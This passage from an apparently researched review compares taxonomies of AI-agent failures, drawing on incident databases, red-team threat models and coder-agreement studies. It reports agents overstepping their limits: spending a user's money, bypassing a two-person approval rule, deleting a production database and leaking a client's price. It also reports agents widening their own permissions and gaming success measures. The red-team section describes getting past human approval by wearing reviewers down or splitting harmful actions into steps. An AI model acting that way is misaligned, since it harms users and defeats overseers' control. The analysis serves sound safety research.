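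Li and colleagues tested whether their categories would cover newer failures by freezing the taxonomy and applying it to 12 studies published after their original search. Of the 69 failures in those studies, 68 fitted an existing type. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the 65 types include general ones for failures that lack the evidence for a finer label. All 69 failures also came from papers, so the test provides little evidence of how well the taxonomy would cover new bug reports.

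The taxonomy is meant to help engineers decide where to investigate. Among the GitHub failures in which an agent was trying to act during execution, 61% were due mainly to something outside the agent. Li and colleagues inspected 50 failures and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of these were external failures, and developers had fixed all of them outside the agent. The other seven were agent failures, and developers had fixed four of them in the agent. This fits the idea that knowing what is responsible for a failure helps engineers find a remedy, although nobody has yet tested whether engineers who use the taxonomy repair failures faster.

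### Incidents that reached the public

A developer who finds a bug may never learn how it affected users. Wang and colleagues started from the harm instead, using two public collections of incidents, the AIAAIC repository (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505). Both summarise publicly reported cases and link to the coverage, most of it in the press.

Agent involvement is not reliably recorded, so Wang and colleagues compiled a list of 98 agent products and retrieved the incidents involving them. They then added incidents tagged "agentic" or with "agent" or "bot" in the title. This produced 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. After reading the linked reports, they kept 695 incidents and excluded 135 that did not involve a real agent, 52 without actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the harm did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

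They also checked what the search had missed, which few studies of this kind do. In a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records they had not retrieved, 23 belonged in the study. If the sample is representative, the search missed roughly 230 relevant incidents, about a quarter of the total. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the missed incidents cast more doubt on the counts than on the list of categories.

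The repositories overlap very little. Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC incidents with 16 from the AI Incident Database, all with "agent" in the title, and found six in both, which is 20% of the 30 distinct incidents. The overlap seems even lower in the larger set of candidates, with 29 duplicates among 950 incidents (about 3%), although comparing titles and descriptions may have missed some matches. A study that used one repository would therefore have worked with a substantially different set of incidents from a study that used the other. Both repositories contain incidents that somebody made public, so failures that a company caught internally, or that nobody noticed, are mostly absent.

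The taxonomy has 12 failure modes, and one incident can involve several. Wang and colleagues also coded the agent's autonomy in each incident as low if the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent took the lead and the user only delegated, approved or observed. The table shows the percentage of incidents at each autonomy level that involved each failure mode.

| Failure mode | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
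|---|---|---|
| Unclear whether the user is dealing with an AI, or in what role | 14% | 10% |
| Unclear where information came from | 41% | 17% |
| User cannot see what the agent is doing | 4% | 8% |
| User cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 10% | 15% |
| Agent goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 38% | 38% |
| Failure goes undetected | 25% | 16% |
| No time to intervene | 1% | 22% |
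| Attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 6% | 7% |
| No effective way to repair the damage | 5% | 8% |
| Behaviour drifts over repeated use | 9% | 5% |
| Delegated authority extends to new activities | 4% | 12% |
| Unhealthy dependence on the agent | 11% | 2% |

Wang and colleagues found that all 12 modes occur at both low and high autonomy, but in different forms. One mode is going beyond the user's request. At low autonomy, a student asked an image tool for a more professional headshot, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes, though she could discard the picture. At high autonomy, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it spent about $31 of the journalist's money on a dozen.

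The finding is weaker than it may sound because Wang and colleagues developed the modes from both kinds of incident together, and most of the incidents were low-autonomy. They acknowledge that a collection with more autonomous agents might have led to different categories. Some modes are also rare at one level of autonomy. Only six low-autonomy incidents left no time to intervene, and only five high-autonomy incidents involved unhealthy dependence. The difference in time to intervene follows partly from the definitions, since an agent that acts while its user is away necessarily leaves the user less time to react.

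Product age may explain some of the rest. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so the comparison is partly between old and new products. The study also covers a broader range of systems than the trace studies, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot from 2016, Tesla's Autopilot and an Apple feature that summarises news alerts. Anyone comparing these counts with failures in traces would first have to remove such systems.

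Incident records are good at showing who was harmed, including people who never used the agent. One agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waitlist, and could not restore the person's place when its user asked it to. A benchmark that checked only whether the agent had completed its user's booking would have missed this harm.

The records are much weaker on how the failure happened. According to Wang and colleagues, neither repository records the agent's level of autonomy, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was an approval step or whether anyone could undo the result. The coders had to work these out from the source reports where they could. Much of the repositories' material is English-language journalism, and press coverage tends to favour severe outcomes and consumer products. The 38% figure for agents exceeding their instructions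 therefore applies to the public record, and the share among everyday failures could be quite different.

Wang and colleagues intend the taxonomy for designers, who can go through the 12 modes before release and ask what a user could see, stop and undo. The categories suit this purpose because they describe the user's position. They are less helpful to an engineer looking for a defect, because a bad plan, a broken service and a faulty permission could all leave the user with no time to react.

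### Failures that a security team expects

Security teams use threat models, structured lists of how a system could fail or be attacked, to prepare for incidents before they happen. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published one for agents in April 2025. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* covers both existing systems and ones that people expected to build. To compile it, Bryan, Severi and colleagues tested systems, reviewed code and earlier research, interviewed outside developers and consulted teams across Microsoft.

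The taxonomy contains 27 failure modes. It separates security failures, which threaten a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society. It also separates failures unique to agents from those already seen in other AI systems.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to agents | 4 modes, such as an organisation losing knowledge | 6 modes, such as an attacker impersonating an agent |
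| Seen in other AI systems | 7 modes, such as invented facts | 10 modes, such as hidden instructions in outside content |

Bryan and colleagues devote 16 of their 27 modes to security and only one each to misinterpreted instructions and hallucinations, almost the reverse of the balance in the taxonomies built from traces. They left out failures that agents inherit from the underlying model, unless acting as an agent adds something new. This makes sense for a security team, but it means that the short list of reasoning failures is not evidence that such failures are unimportant.

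A threat model can include harms that hardly anyone would report. For example, if a company hands a task to agents, its staff may forget how to do it over several years. That loss could matter a great deal without causing a crash, a failed run or a newspaper story. Because threat models can include such cases, a category's presence in one doesn't show that the failure has happened, let alone how often.

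Microsoft's descriptions differ on how much of the first version of its taxonomy was based on observed failures. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) puts internal red teaming first and presents the taxonomy as grounded in "concrete and realistic failures". *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) calls the same version "largely forward-looking". Both descriptions can be true if the team had observed some of the failures and anticipated the rest, but readers can't assume that all 27 modes come from observed failures.

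The second version, published in June 2026, draws on a year of attacks by the red team on deployed agents. It adds seven modes:

- tampering with plugins, tools or other components that an agent obtains from third parties
- diverting an agent to a different goal without taking it over completely
- a compromised agent claiming a false identity or extra permissions
- misleading an agent through what it sees on a screen
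- planting information early in a session that biases later steps
- abusing the protocols that connect agents to tools
- getting an agent to reveal how it works internally

Some of the seven additions describe threats that the first version had barely covered. Microsoft writes that the first version had no meaningful precedent for the attack through screen content, because agents that operate graphical interfaces had since moved from research into ordinary use. Other additions divide existing categories more finely. For example, the first version already covered compromised agents but did not clearly separate taking over an agent from redirecting its goal. Because not all seven are new dangers, the growth of the list is a poor measure of how much riskier agents became during the year.

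The update also reports that the red team succeeded most consistently at getting around human approval, for instance by wearing people down with requests or by splitting a harmful action into steps that looked harmless. This is evidence that approval steps can fail against a skilled attacker. However, Microsoft describes the frequency only as "very high", without giving the number of attempts, and the red team chose what to attack. We therefore can't infer from this result how often approval fails in everyday use, when usually nobody is trying to defeat it.

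Human approval can also fail without an attacker. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve certain changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Microsoft's list of security failures includes bypassing human approval, but a team that tested only for attacks could miss a bypass like this one.

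Other security taxonomies have started to cover failures that don't require an attacker. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* announces a second version of the company's taxonomy, which adds a group called "Agentic Autonomy Failures" in response to agents that widen their own permissions, replace their goals or game the measure of their success.

Microsoft wrote its taxonomy for engineers who design agents, security staff who test them and managers responsible for risk. It advises them to ask, for each failure mode, whether it could occur in their system and whether they would detect it. A failure that has never happened can deserve as much attention in this exercise as a common one, so the lack of frequency data matters less than it would in a research study.

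### One deletion in different records

The same event can look very different in different records. In another of Wang and colleagues' incidents, a coding agent doing routine work for the company PocketOS deleted the company's production database and backups in about nine seconds. The agent used an access token for the hosting service Railway that was meant for managing domain names but also permitted deletion.

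Wang and colleagues use the case as an example of their category for incidents that leave no time to intervene. A security engineer using Bryan and colleagues' list would probably start with "incorrect permissions", because the token allowed far more than it needed to. Under Li and colleagues' rules, coders would have to decide whether the agent was mainly responsible or whether the token makes it a mixed failure. Shah and colleagues would find the case only if one of their 40 projects had fixed something in response, and the most obvious fix, a token with fewer permissions, would be made outside those projects. An annotator with the full trace could look for the step where the agent decided to use the token. That may be the only way to learn whether the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a reckless way to do it.

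## Mapping one taxonomy onto another

A mapping is a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. If taxonomies differed only in their category names, a good mapping would let a reader convert one group's failure counts into another's. Coding one simple failure under several taxonomies is a quick way to see how far such conversion works.

### A retry loop under five taxonomies

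In the calendar example, the agent corrected the rejected date straight away. Suppose instead that the agent finds an hour when everyone really is free but writes the date in the wrong format. The calendar tool rejects the call with an error message that gives the right format. The agent ignores the message and repeats the same call until it reaches its turn limit, so no invitations go out.

| Taxonomy | Likely label | Words that decide it | How clear is it? |
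|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Repeating steps | "previously completed steps" | Doubtful, because the call never succeeded |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Formatting error for the first call, "resource abuse" for the repeats | "repeated tool calls" | Fairly clear |
| Barke and colleagues | Invalid invocation | "values that fail schema validation" | Clear if the first call is the critical failure |
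| Li and colleagues | Failure of the agent's self-regulation | "repeated failed retry" | Clear for the repeats, doubtful for the first call |
| Wang and colleagues | None yet | "properties of the deployment rather than of the model" | Depends on facts about the user |

Whether the MAST label "repeating steps" applies depends on the word "completed" in its definition. The agent attempted the same step many times without completing it, so a strict coder could leave the label unmarked. Later papers reword the definition and settle the question differently. *EDGE* (2026), which presents a method for finding several errors in one run, describes step repetition as repeating a task "already completed with a result", which excludes the loop. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to agents that carry out investigations, describes it as repeating "previously executed steps without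 progress", which includes the loop. Two studies that both use MAST's step repetition label could therefore code this run differently.

MAST's data contain a similar loop, in which the phone agent that used an email address as its username repeatedly failed to log in. Cemri and colleagues present that run as an example of withholding information. By contrast, *Diagnosing with Insights* has a category called "step loop" for steps that repeat "the same action or intent without advancing the task". That definition doesn't require the step to have succeeded, so the calendar loop clearly belongs there.

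The doubt about the invalid invocation arises because Barke and colleagues describe the critical failure in two ways, as the "first unrecoverable failure" and as the earliest failure "from which the agent does not recover". The agent could easily have recovered from the badly formatted date but never did. The critical failure is therefore the first call under the second description, but under the first it might be a much later step, when the agent was about to run out of turns. A coder who chose a later step might prefer "misinterpretation of tool output". To apply that category's checklist, though, the coder must judge whether the agent stated or implied some reasoning based on the output, which is hard when the agent silently repeats a call.

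Li and colleagues discuss almost the same case and label it a failure of self-regulation, the capability that covers monitoring and recovery. Under their boundary rules, however, coders should also prefer the point where the responsible defect entered the workflow. Here that is the badly formatted date, which would count as tool misuse. Because they label single faults, a coder could also record two separate failures.

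Wang and colleagues' categories describe the user's position, so the loop alone is not enough to assign one. The incident might count as an undetected failure if the user wrongly believed the invitations had gone out. If the user was watching and booked the meeting by hand, there might be no incident to record.

### Changing one fact

Now suppose the calendar service had changed its date format that morning. The agent's call matched the tool description its developers had supplied. The error message, the repeated calls and the missing invitations are the same as before.

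Only two of the five codings clearly change. Deshpande and colleagues have a category for incorrect tool definitions, which would probably replace the formatting error label, but the repeated calls would still be resource abuse. Li and colleagues move responsibility from the agent to the service when a valid request fails because an interface has changed. The agent in this example also ignored a message explaining what to do, so their "mixed" label is defensible too, though their coders assigned it to only 10 of the 1,196 GitHub failures.

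The label from Barke and colleagues probably stays the same. Their checklist covers whether the tool reported a validation error, which it did, but not whether the agent had any way to know about the new format. If the service had instead shut down its old address, so that the agent could not connect, the label would change to "system failure".

A changed interface can fall under Li and colleagues' "external API/tool failure" without falling under "system failure", so matching the two taxonomies by name can produce errors even when the names seem equivalent. The MAST coding also stays the same, because none of its modes depends on why the tool rejected the call. The change doesn't settle anything about the user's position either.

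### What published mappings have found

63% of the GitHub failures that Li and colleagues collected belong to types with no MAST counterpart, as do 67% of the failures they took from research papers. But every MAST mode matches at least one of their 65 types.

When they checked 50 randomly chosen failures individually, they put the number that MAST could not express at 39 (78%), whereas the mapping between types had implied 33 (66%) for the same sample. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50. These totals are enough to work out the full breakdown:

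| | Individual check: MAST can express it | Individual check: MAST cannot express it |
|---|---|---|
| The failure's type has a MAST counterpart | 7 | 10 |
| The failure's type has no MAST counterpart | 4 | 29 |

The top row matters most for converting counts. Of the 17 failures whose type had a MAST counterpart, MAST could express only seven when each failure was checked individually. Kappa for the two methods is about 0.32, well below the 0.60 that McHugh regards as the minimum. The overall percentages look closer because disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out.

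With only fifty failures, and ten disagreements one way and four the other, the gap between 66% and 78% could be due to chance. The individual judgments could also be wrong. Still, the result is a good reason not to relabel particular failures using the mapping. A likely explanation is that a type can resemble a MAST mode in general while a particular failure of that type lacks something the mode requires, such as a second agent.

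Barke and colleagues report a much smaller mismatch. They ran their automatic diagnosis tool on 1,022 MAST traces, and 7.6% received a label with no MAST counterpart. The four labels without a counterpart are invalid invocation, a request that no tool supports, a block by safety policies or access restrictions, and system failure.

No single percentage describes how many agent failures MAST misses. Most of the difference between 7.6% and 63% probably comes from the source data. MAST's traces come from the kind of system it was designed to describe, while GitHub bug reports contain many broken tools and services. The lower figure also depends on what counts as a counterpart in MAST. No MAST mode names misinterpreted tool output, but Barke and colleagues don't list it among the labels missing from MAST. This failure is common, so counting it as missing would raise the 7.6%, perhaps by a lot.

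#### The nearest category can mean the opposite

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* identifies 20 failure modes for agents that represent different people and keep their information private. It describes how each one relates to MAST, not just which ones match.

| Relation to MAST | Modes | Example | Nearest MAST mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared: occurs in both settings | 5 | Filing a result before another agent has replied | Stopping too early |
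| Sharper: takes a more acute form when agents are separate | 6 | Never contacting an agent that holds needed material | Not asking for clarification |
| Reframed: changes meaning depending on whom the agent represents | 2 | Revealing private information | Withholding information |
| Native: has no MAST counterpart | 7 | Colluding with other buyers against a market's rules | None |

Reframed modes make combined counts misleading. Agents in a MAST system share a goal, so an agent fails if it withholds useful information from another agent, whereas an agent in a negotiation can fail by sharing it. In one run, a seller's agent revealed its client's $350,000 reservation price to the buyer's agent, despite instructions not to. The nearest MAST mode is "withholding information", so a mapping that kept only the nearest match would count disclosures and refusals to disclose together.

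The 13 modes with a MAST counterpart map onto nine MAST modes. For instance, two failures to check another agent's claims both match "missing or incomplete verification". A reader could convert these labels to MAST's with some loss of detail, but could not convert a MAST count back without rereading the traces.

Step repetition has no counterpart in this mapping, but its absence is at least partly a matter of definition. The mode "delegation without integration" includes agents that keep asking another agent for something after being told it is unavailable. As teams grew, these requests turned into endless loops of questions with no finished result. This closely resembles the calendar loop, with another agent in place of the tool, but the mapping matches this mode to "ignoring another agent's input".

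#### Splitting a category by its cause

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts MAST to single agents that operate websites and desktop software through the screen. It removes failure modes that need several agents, such as disobeying a role, and reinterprets others. For example, a communication breakdown between agents becomes a single agent losing information between steps.

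They also split step repetition in two. If the agent cannot think of another approach, the repetition is a planning failure. If it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that its action had no effect, the repetition is a failure to use feedback. They describe this distinction as "causal rather than visual". In one run, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing no results, which they coded as a failure to use feedback.

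Of the 122 genuine failures in Dong and colleagues' sample, 20 were planning loops and 36 were repetitions that ignored feedback. The sum of these does not give the number of MAST step repetitions, because the second category also includes some of MAST's verification failures. The mapping also reverses the meaning of one MAST category. "Not knowing when to stop" describes agents that continue unnecessarily, but Dong and colleagues assign it to their category for stopping too early.

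#### Choosing a different moment

Datasets can also disagree about when a run went wrong. In the Magentic-One run described earlier, in which the system recovered from its first problem, Who&When labels step 3 as the cause and Barke and colleagues label step 33. The choice of step also affects the category. Barke and colleagues annotated a failure at step 17 as not following instructions, but the one at step 33 as inventing information. They use this run to illustrate that the step marked in Who&When is "not always the critical failure" by their definition. We can't estimate from one run how often the two datasets would choose different steps.

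### Six choices behind the disagreements

The retry loop and the published mappings point to six choices that affect which label a failure gets. Some of the resulting differences are translatable, meaning a reader with good enough records could convert one label into the other. Others are substantive, because the research groups disagree about what happened or what should count as a failure.

| Choice | How it affects the retry loop | Can a reader convert the labels? |
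|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One mark for the run, or a separate error for each call | Yes, from smaller units to larger ones |
| Moment | The first bad call, the first ignored message or the last turn | Yes, if the dataset records every failure and its step |
| Number of labels | Bad formatting, repetition or both | Yes, from several to one, given a rule for choosing |
| Symptom or cause | "Repeated call" or "did not use feedback" | Only with evidence about the cause |
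| Responsibility | The agent, the calendar service or both | Only after agreeing who should have prevented the failure |
| Purpose | A failed task, wasted calls or a misled user | Often not, because some records omit what others need |

The first three are mostly a matter of record-keeping. Barke and colleagues recorded every failure they found in a run, with its step, category and reason, before choosing the critical one. One Magentic-One run has 22 entries. Most are repeats of two problems: a browsing agent could not find information for a particular date, and the coordinating agent kept trying to get the answer by email. A reader could count all 22, as Deshpande and colleagues would, or record each type of problem once, as Cemri and colleagues would. A single mark for the whole run cannot be converted back into separate entries, because it does not show how often a failure occurred, or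 when.

A reader can reduce several labels to one but cannot restore labels that coders never recorded. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run because failures "can involve several interacting causes". To compare its results with those from a taxonomy that allows only one label, a reader would need a rule for choosing the main failure, such as the first one the agents did not recover from.

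### How a failure looks and what caused it

Researchers who study human error had to distinguish symptoms from causes long before AI agents existed. In the 1990s the psychologist Erik Hollnagel borrowed two terms from genetics to do this. The phenotype of an erroneous action is how it appears to an observer, for example as a repetition, an omission or a delay. The genotype is its cause. An observer can record a phenotype directly but has to infer the genotype, and one phenotype can have several possible genotypes.

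The repeated calendar call is a phenotype. Its genotype could be a failure to read the error message, a lack of other ideas, or a context so long that the agent loses track of its earlier attempts. *Diagnosing with Insights* uses "step loop" to describe the phenotype, while Dong and colleagues ask coders to choose between two genotypes. Coders could all agree that the agent repeated itself but disagree about why.

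MAST contains both kinds of category. A reader can see repeated steps in the trace, while losing the conversation history is closer to an explanation. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that different root causes can look similar. Missing information, for instance, might mean that one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the system lost it from the context. In the April 2025 version of their study, the two most strongly correlated modes (0.63) were losing the conversation history and unexpectedly restarting the conversation. The restart could easily be a visible effect of the lost history, but MAST places the two modes in different groups.

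A phenotype may not indicate that something went wrong. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found step repetition in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, and suggests that some repetition is a natural part of exploring a problem. That comparison is more informative than the paper's list of how common each MAST mode is. The list is supposed to describe the paper's own runs, but several of its figures, including 15.7% for step repetition, are identical to those MAST reports for its 1,642 runs, so they are probably not new evidence.

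Engineers make a different distinction, between faults, errors and failures. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set it out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004):

- A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service.
- An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

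In the original retry loop, the failure is that no invitations went out, and the badly formatted date is an error. The fault could lie in the model, its instructions, or the surrounding software, which allowed the agent to send the same rejected call repeatedly. In the changed version, the outdated tool description is a fault, and the agent may have formatted its first call as a competent programmer would have.

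The same event can also have two of these names, depending on where one draws the system's boundary. If the calendar service stops accepting calls it used to accept, its operators might call that a failure of the service. For the agent's developers, it is an external fault that their system has to tolerate. A mapping that matches "failure" with "failure" could therefore pair a cause with an outcome.

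Agent researchers rarely use the three words in this way. Deshpande and colleagues label both badly formatted output and missing access keys as "errors", though an engineer would call the missing keys faults. Shah and colleagues use "faults" in a sense closer to the engineering one, because they studied defects that developers had found and fixed. Li and colleagues find the older distinction useful, but point out that it does not identify the stage, such as planning or execution, at which an agent's problem occurs.

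Many agent taxonomies would be easier to map onto one another if they had separate fields for the visible symptom, the suspected fault and the final outcome. Readers could then compare symptoms even where the causes were uncertain. But the fault entry would often remain a guess, because nobody can inspect a language model for a faulty line of code as they can an ordinary program.

### Who should have prevented the failure?

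Researchers can agree on every event in a run and still assign responsibility differently. Dong and colleagues checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In 16 of them, the agent had completed the task and the benchmark's automatic check was wrong. In another seven, the task was broken. One such task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. Researchers who accepted the benchmarks' scores would have looked for an agent failure in all 23 runs.

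In one of the broken tasks, a restaurant search ended at a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out. Barke and colleagues would code that as a block by access restrictions and count it among the agent's critical failures. A reader can partly correct for this difference by removing the category from one of the datasets. The correction is imperfect because it also removes refusals under safety policies, which may be more informative about the agent.

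The case of the changed calendar interface is harder to resolve. One engineer might argue that a competent agent reads error messages, so the agent is responsible. Another might blame the service for changing its format without notice, or the developers for supplying an outdated description. A complete trace would not settle the argument, because the engineers disagree about what each party should have done. A shared rule could make their labels consistent, but only by choosing one of these views.

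### Failures that only some purposes reveal

A taxonomy's purpose can determine whether coders record an event at all. In one AppWorld run, the user wanted the first ten songs in a playlist. Two agents took ten rounds of messages to retrieve the songs one at a time, although a single request could have returned all ten. Cemri and colleagues excluded this kind of inefficiency from MAST to focus on whether systems complete their tasks correctly. Coders using Deshpande and colleagues' taxonomy, which is meant to help developers debug and improve their agents, could record the unnecessary calls as resource abuse.

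Both decisions are reasonable, but no mapping can recover inefficiencies that coders using MAST left out. Converting MAST's counts would make wasted calls appear rare because the study did not count them. The same problem arises with the user's point of view. According to Wang and colleagues, benchmarks fix the user's role in advance, so they cannot test how an outcome changes when the user knows more or can stop the agent. To add the user's point of view to a record of the retry loop, a researcher would have to find out what the user saw while the agent repeated its call.

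## How far human coders agree

Matching two taxonomies helps little if coders cannot apply either consistently. Published agreement scores for agent taxonomies vary widely. For MAST alone, kappa ranges from 0.24 to 0.92 with the same three coders.

### High scores from small samples

Cemri and colleagues measured agreement on MAST in three rounds of five runs each. With the draft taxonomy, the coders reached a kappa of 0.24. After revising it, they reached 0.92 on five new runs, one from each system, and 0.84 on another five. Resolving disagreements took about ten hours over the three rounds.

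The headline figure of 0.88 matches the average of the last two rounds, which covered ten runs. The April 2025 version of the paper attributes the figure to 15 runs, but that total includes five from the first round, whose score is not in the average. Leaving out the first round is reasonable because it tested a draft.

Each coder made 70 yes/no decisions per round, one for each of 14 failure modes in each of five runs. If the coders marked about 2.5 modes per run, as in the March data, a kappa of 0.92 corresponds to about two disagreements between two coders, and 0.84 to about three. One extra disagreement would lower kappa by roughly 0.05, so we can learn almost nothing from the difference between the two rounds.

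Cemri and colleagues also tried the finished taxonomy on two systems they had not used to build it, OpenManus and Magentic-One, and reported a kappa of 0.79. This is better evidence that the definitions work on new material than the 0.88 is, although it still comes from the team that wrote them.

Barke and colleagues had three coders label the same 30 runs. The kappas for the three pairs of coders were 0.87, 0.90 and 0.93, and the paper gives their mean as 0.89. If the nine categories were about as common in these runs as in the full dataset, each pair disagreed on only two or three runs. The coders then used their disagreements to refine the definitions, so the published definitions are probably a little clearer than the ones they tested.

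However, all 30 runs came from the three groups of tasks that the team had used to develop its categories. The agreement score does not cover the 45 runs from earlier datasets, which would have been a harder test. The score also mainly measures agreement on categories. If two coders both chose "misinterpretation of tool output" but pointed to different steps, kappa would count that as agreement.

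### Lower scores from larger samples

Li and colleagues got kappas of about 0.3 to 0.4 in pilot coding, which they attributed to ambiguous boundary cases and to coders reading the finer categories differently. After they revised and froze the codebook, a second coder with 14 years of computer science experience practised on separate cases. This coder then labelled 150 GitHub failures and 80 from research papers without seeing the original labels.

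| What the coders decided | Kappa, GitHub failures | Kappa, failures from papers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent, something outside it or both were responsible | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage of the workflow | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Capability involved | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Type of failure (65 types) | 0.65 | 0.72 |

If both coders used each label about as often as it appears in the full dataset, they disagreed about responsibility in roughly one in seven GitHub failures and about type in roughly three in ten. That is a respectable result with 65 types, and I trust it more than the higher scores above because the sample is much larger and the second coder worked blind.

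The kappas measure only how well coders agree on the label for a failure that somebody has already identified. A language model had split each bug discussion into single faults, and the researchers had checked the boundaries, so the two coders did not have to agree on where one failure ended and the next began. The second coder also reviewed 50 steps that contained no failure, but Li and colleagues report no agreement score for those.

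*Repair or Resample?* has the largest sample, 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Its four categories adapt modes from MAST, and a run can fall into several. The coders practised on reference examples, then three of them labelled every run independently.

| Category | MAST modes it draws on | Fleiss' kappa | Runs on which all three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating a constraint of the task | Disobeying the task specification | 0.696 | 91% |
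| Repeated or stalled progress | Repeating steps; not knowing when to stop | 0.374 | 69% |
| Unresolved runtime condition | Not asking for clarification; drifting off the task (extended to cover execution failures) | 0.718 | 79% |
| Plan, action and outcome don't match | Acting against one's own reasoning | 0.688 | 83% |
| The exact set of categories | | 0.574 | 52% |

Repetition, the category with the weakest agreement, includes MAST's most common failure mode. Repeated actions are easy to see, but under the coding guide they count only once it is clear from the trace that the agent's plan cannot succeed. One justified retry, or a retry with new parameters, is acceptable. Coders therefore have to judge when the agent should have known its plan would fail, which was also the difficulty with the calendar loop in the previous section.

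The disagreement has a large effect on the failure counts. A fourth coder reviewed all the labels and produced the final ones, in which 288 of the 536 runs (54%) have repeated or stalled progress. In 86 of those 288 runs, none of the three original coders had marked it. Based on the published agreement figures, each original coder marked it in about 21% of runs on average, less than half the final rate.

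The fourth coder also removed 16 constraint violations that the other three had all marked. Either those three were wrong or the fourth coder applied the rule differently, and the agreement scores don't show which.

*Repair or Resample?* also reports a kappa of 0.62 for the main category of each run, but its figures for that label seem inconsistent. Pairs of coders agreed 90% of the time, which would give a kappa of 0.62 only if at least 84% of the coders' choices were the same category. In the final labels, no category is the main one in more than 38% of runs. The fourth coder kept at least one original coder's complete label in 436 of the runs, so the review changed too few labels to explain the difference. The scores for the four separate categories don't have this problem.

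Agreement can also be low for failures other than repetition. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of what multi-agent systems lose by having to coordinate, four experts judged whether agents had grounded what they told each other. Typical failures included stating a count without confirming it. The experts' Fleiss' kappa was 0.398.

### What calibration changes

In calibration rounds, coders compare labels, discuss disagreements and revise the codebook. Agreement scores rose in both studies that measured them before and after calibration, from 0.24 to about 0.9 for MAST and from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8 for Li and colleagues.

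Some of this improvement should carry over to other teams. If coders disagree about whether a failed call counts as a "completed" step and then write the answer into the definition, anyone who reads the definition can apply the same rule. But coders who discuss examples for hours also learn how their colleagues think, and may start to resolve doubtful cases the same way without a written rule. A new team with only the codebook would not have that advantage.

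The rise in MAST's score reflects these effects and at least two others. The coders changed the taxonomy between rounds, and merging two categories that people confuse raises agreement even if nobody understands them better. They also used different runs in each round, and five runs can easily be unusually clear or difficult. To separate these effects, one could give the final codebook to two new groups of coders and let only one group hold calibration discussions.

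Calibration does not rescue every category, either. The coders in *Repair or Resample?* had practised together and still reached only 0.374 on repetition.

### Where did the run go wrong?

To fix an agent, a developer needs to know where the failure happened as well as its category. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in 220 failed runs. The runs came from Magentic-One, from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, and from SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software bugs. For SWE-Agent, the coders treated parts such as planning and tool use as separate agents.

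Before discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for which agent was to blame and 0.64 for which step. The step is harder because two coders can blame the same agent but choose different actions. After joint review, the coders agreed on every label, but the review was meant to produce agreement, so this is not further evidence of reliability. It is unclear how many runs the two alphas cover, because the paper describes dividing the runs evenly among the three coders, and alpha needs at least two labels per run.

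Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent later lets it through, Chen and colleagues assign the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then. *Repair or Resample?* looks for the earliest error that someone could act on and that led to the final failure, which would probably be the invention.

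In *Repair or Resample?*, all three coders placed the failure at the same step in 396 of the 536 runs (74%), and at least two agreed in 96%.

The results look very different in MP-Bench, a dataset of 289 runs of Magentic-One and Captain-Agent introduced in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers hired three experts with five to ten or more years of experience in AI, after interviews and a trial annotation. The experts independently labelled every step and, for each failure, wrote down the reason and what the agent should have done instead. This took about 346 hours in total. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%.

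These percentages leave out the steps that no expert marked, on which the experts agreed. When we include those steps, the published shares imply a Fleiss' kappa below 0.48, depending on how many steps went unmarked. Agreement is still low, but not as low as 16.2% suggests.

### Legitimate disagreement or loose instructions?

In and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement is legitimate. A multi-agent system can often reach the same goal by several routes, and where experts see a failure depends on which route they consider correct. In one example, an analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it is fine to start by writing code. They would blame different steps even though both had read the trace correctly.

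They therefore keep all the labels and rank steps by how many experts marked them, so that a developer can start with the failures all the experts recognised. This is a sensible way to set priorities, whatever caused the disagreement.

The instructions to the experts suggest a less interesting explanation, though. The paper describes the labelled steps as "failure-inducing", but the experts were instructed to judge whether each action was correct or incorrect, and to mark every occurrence of a repeated failure. The instructions included no rule for a mistake that the agent later corrects, or for an action that makes sense given an earlier mistake.

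In the calendar example from the first section, one expert might mark only the step where the agent misread the time zone. Another might also mark the rejected date, the invitations for the wrong hour and the final report that nobody had checked. They would agree on one of four marked steps, a result much like MP-Bench's, even though they understand the run in the same way.

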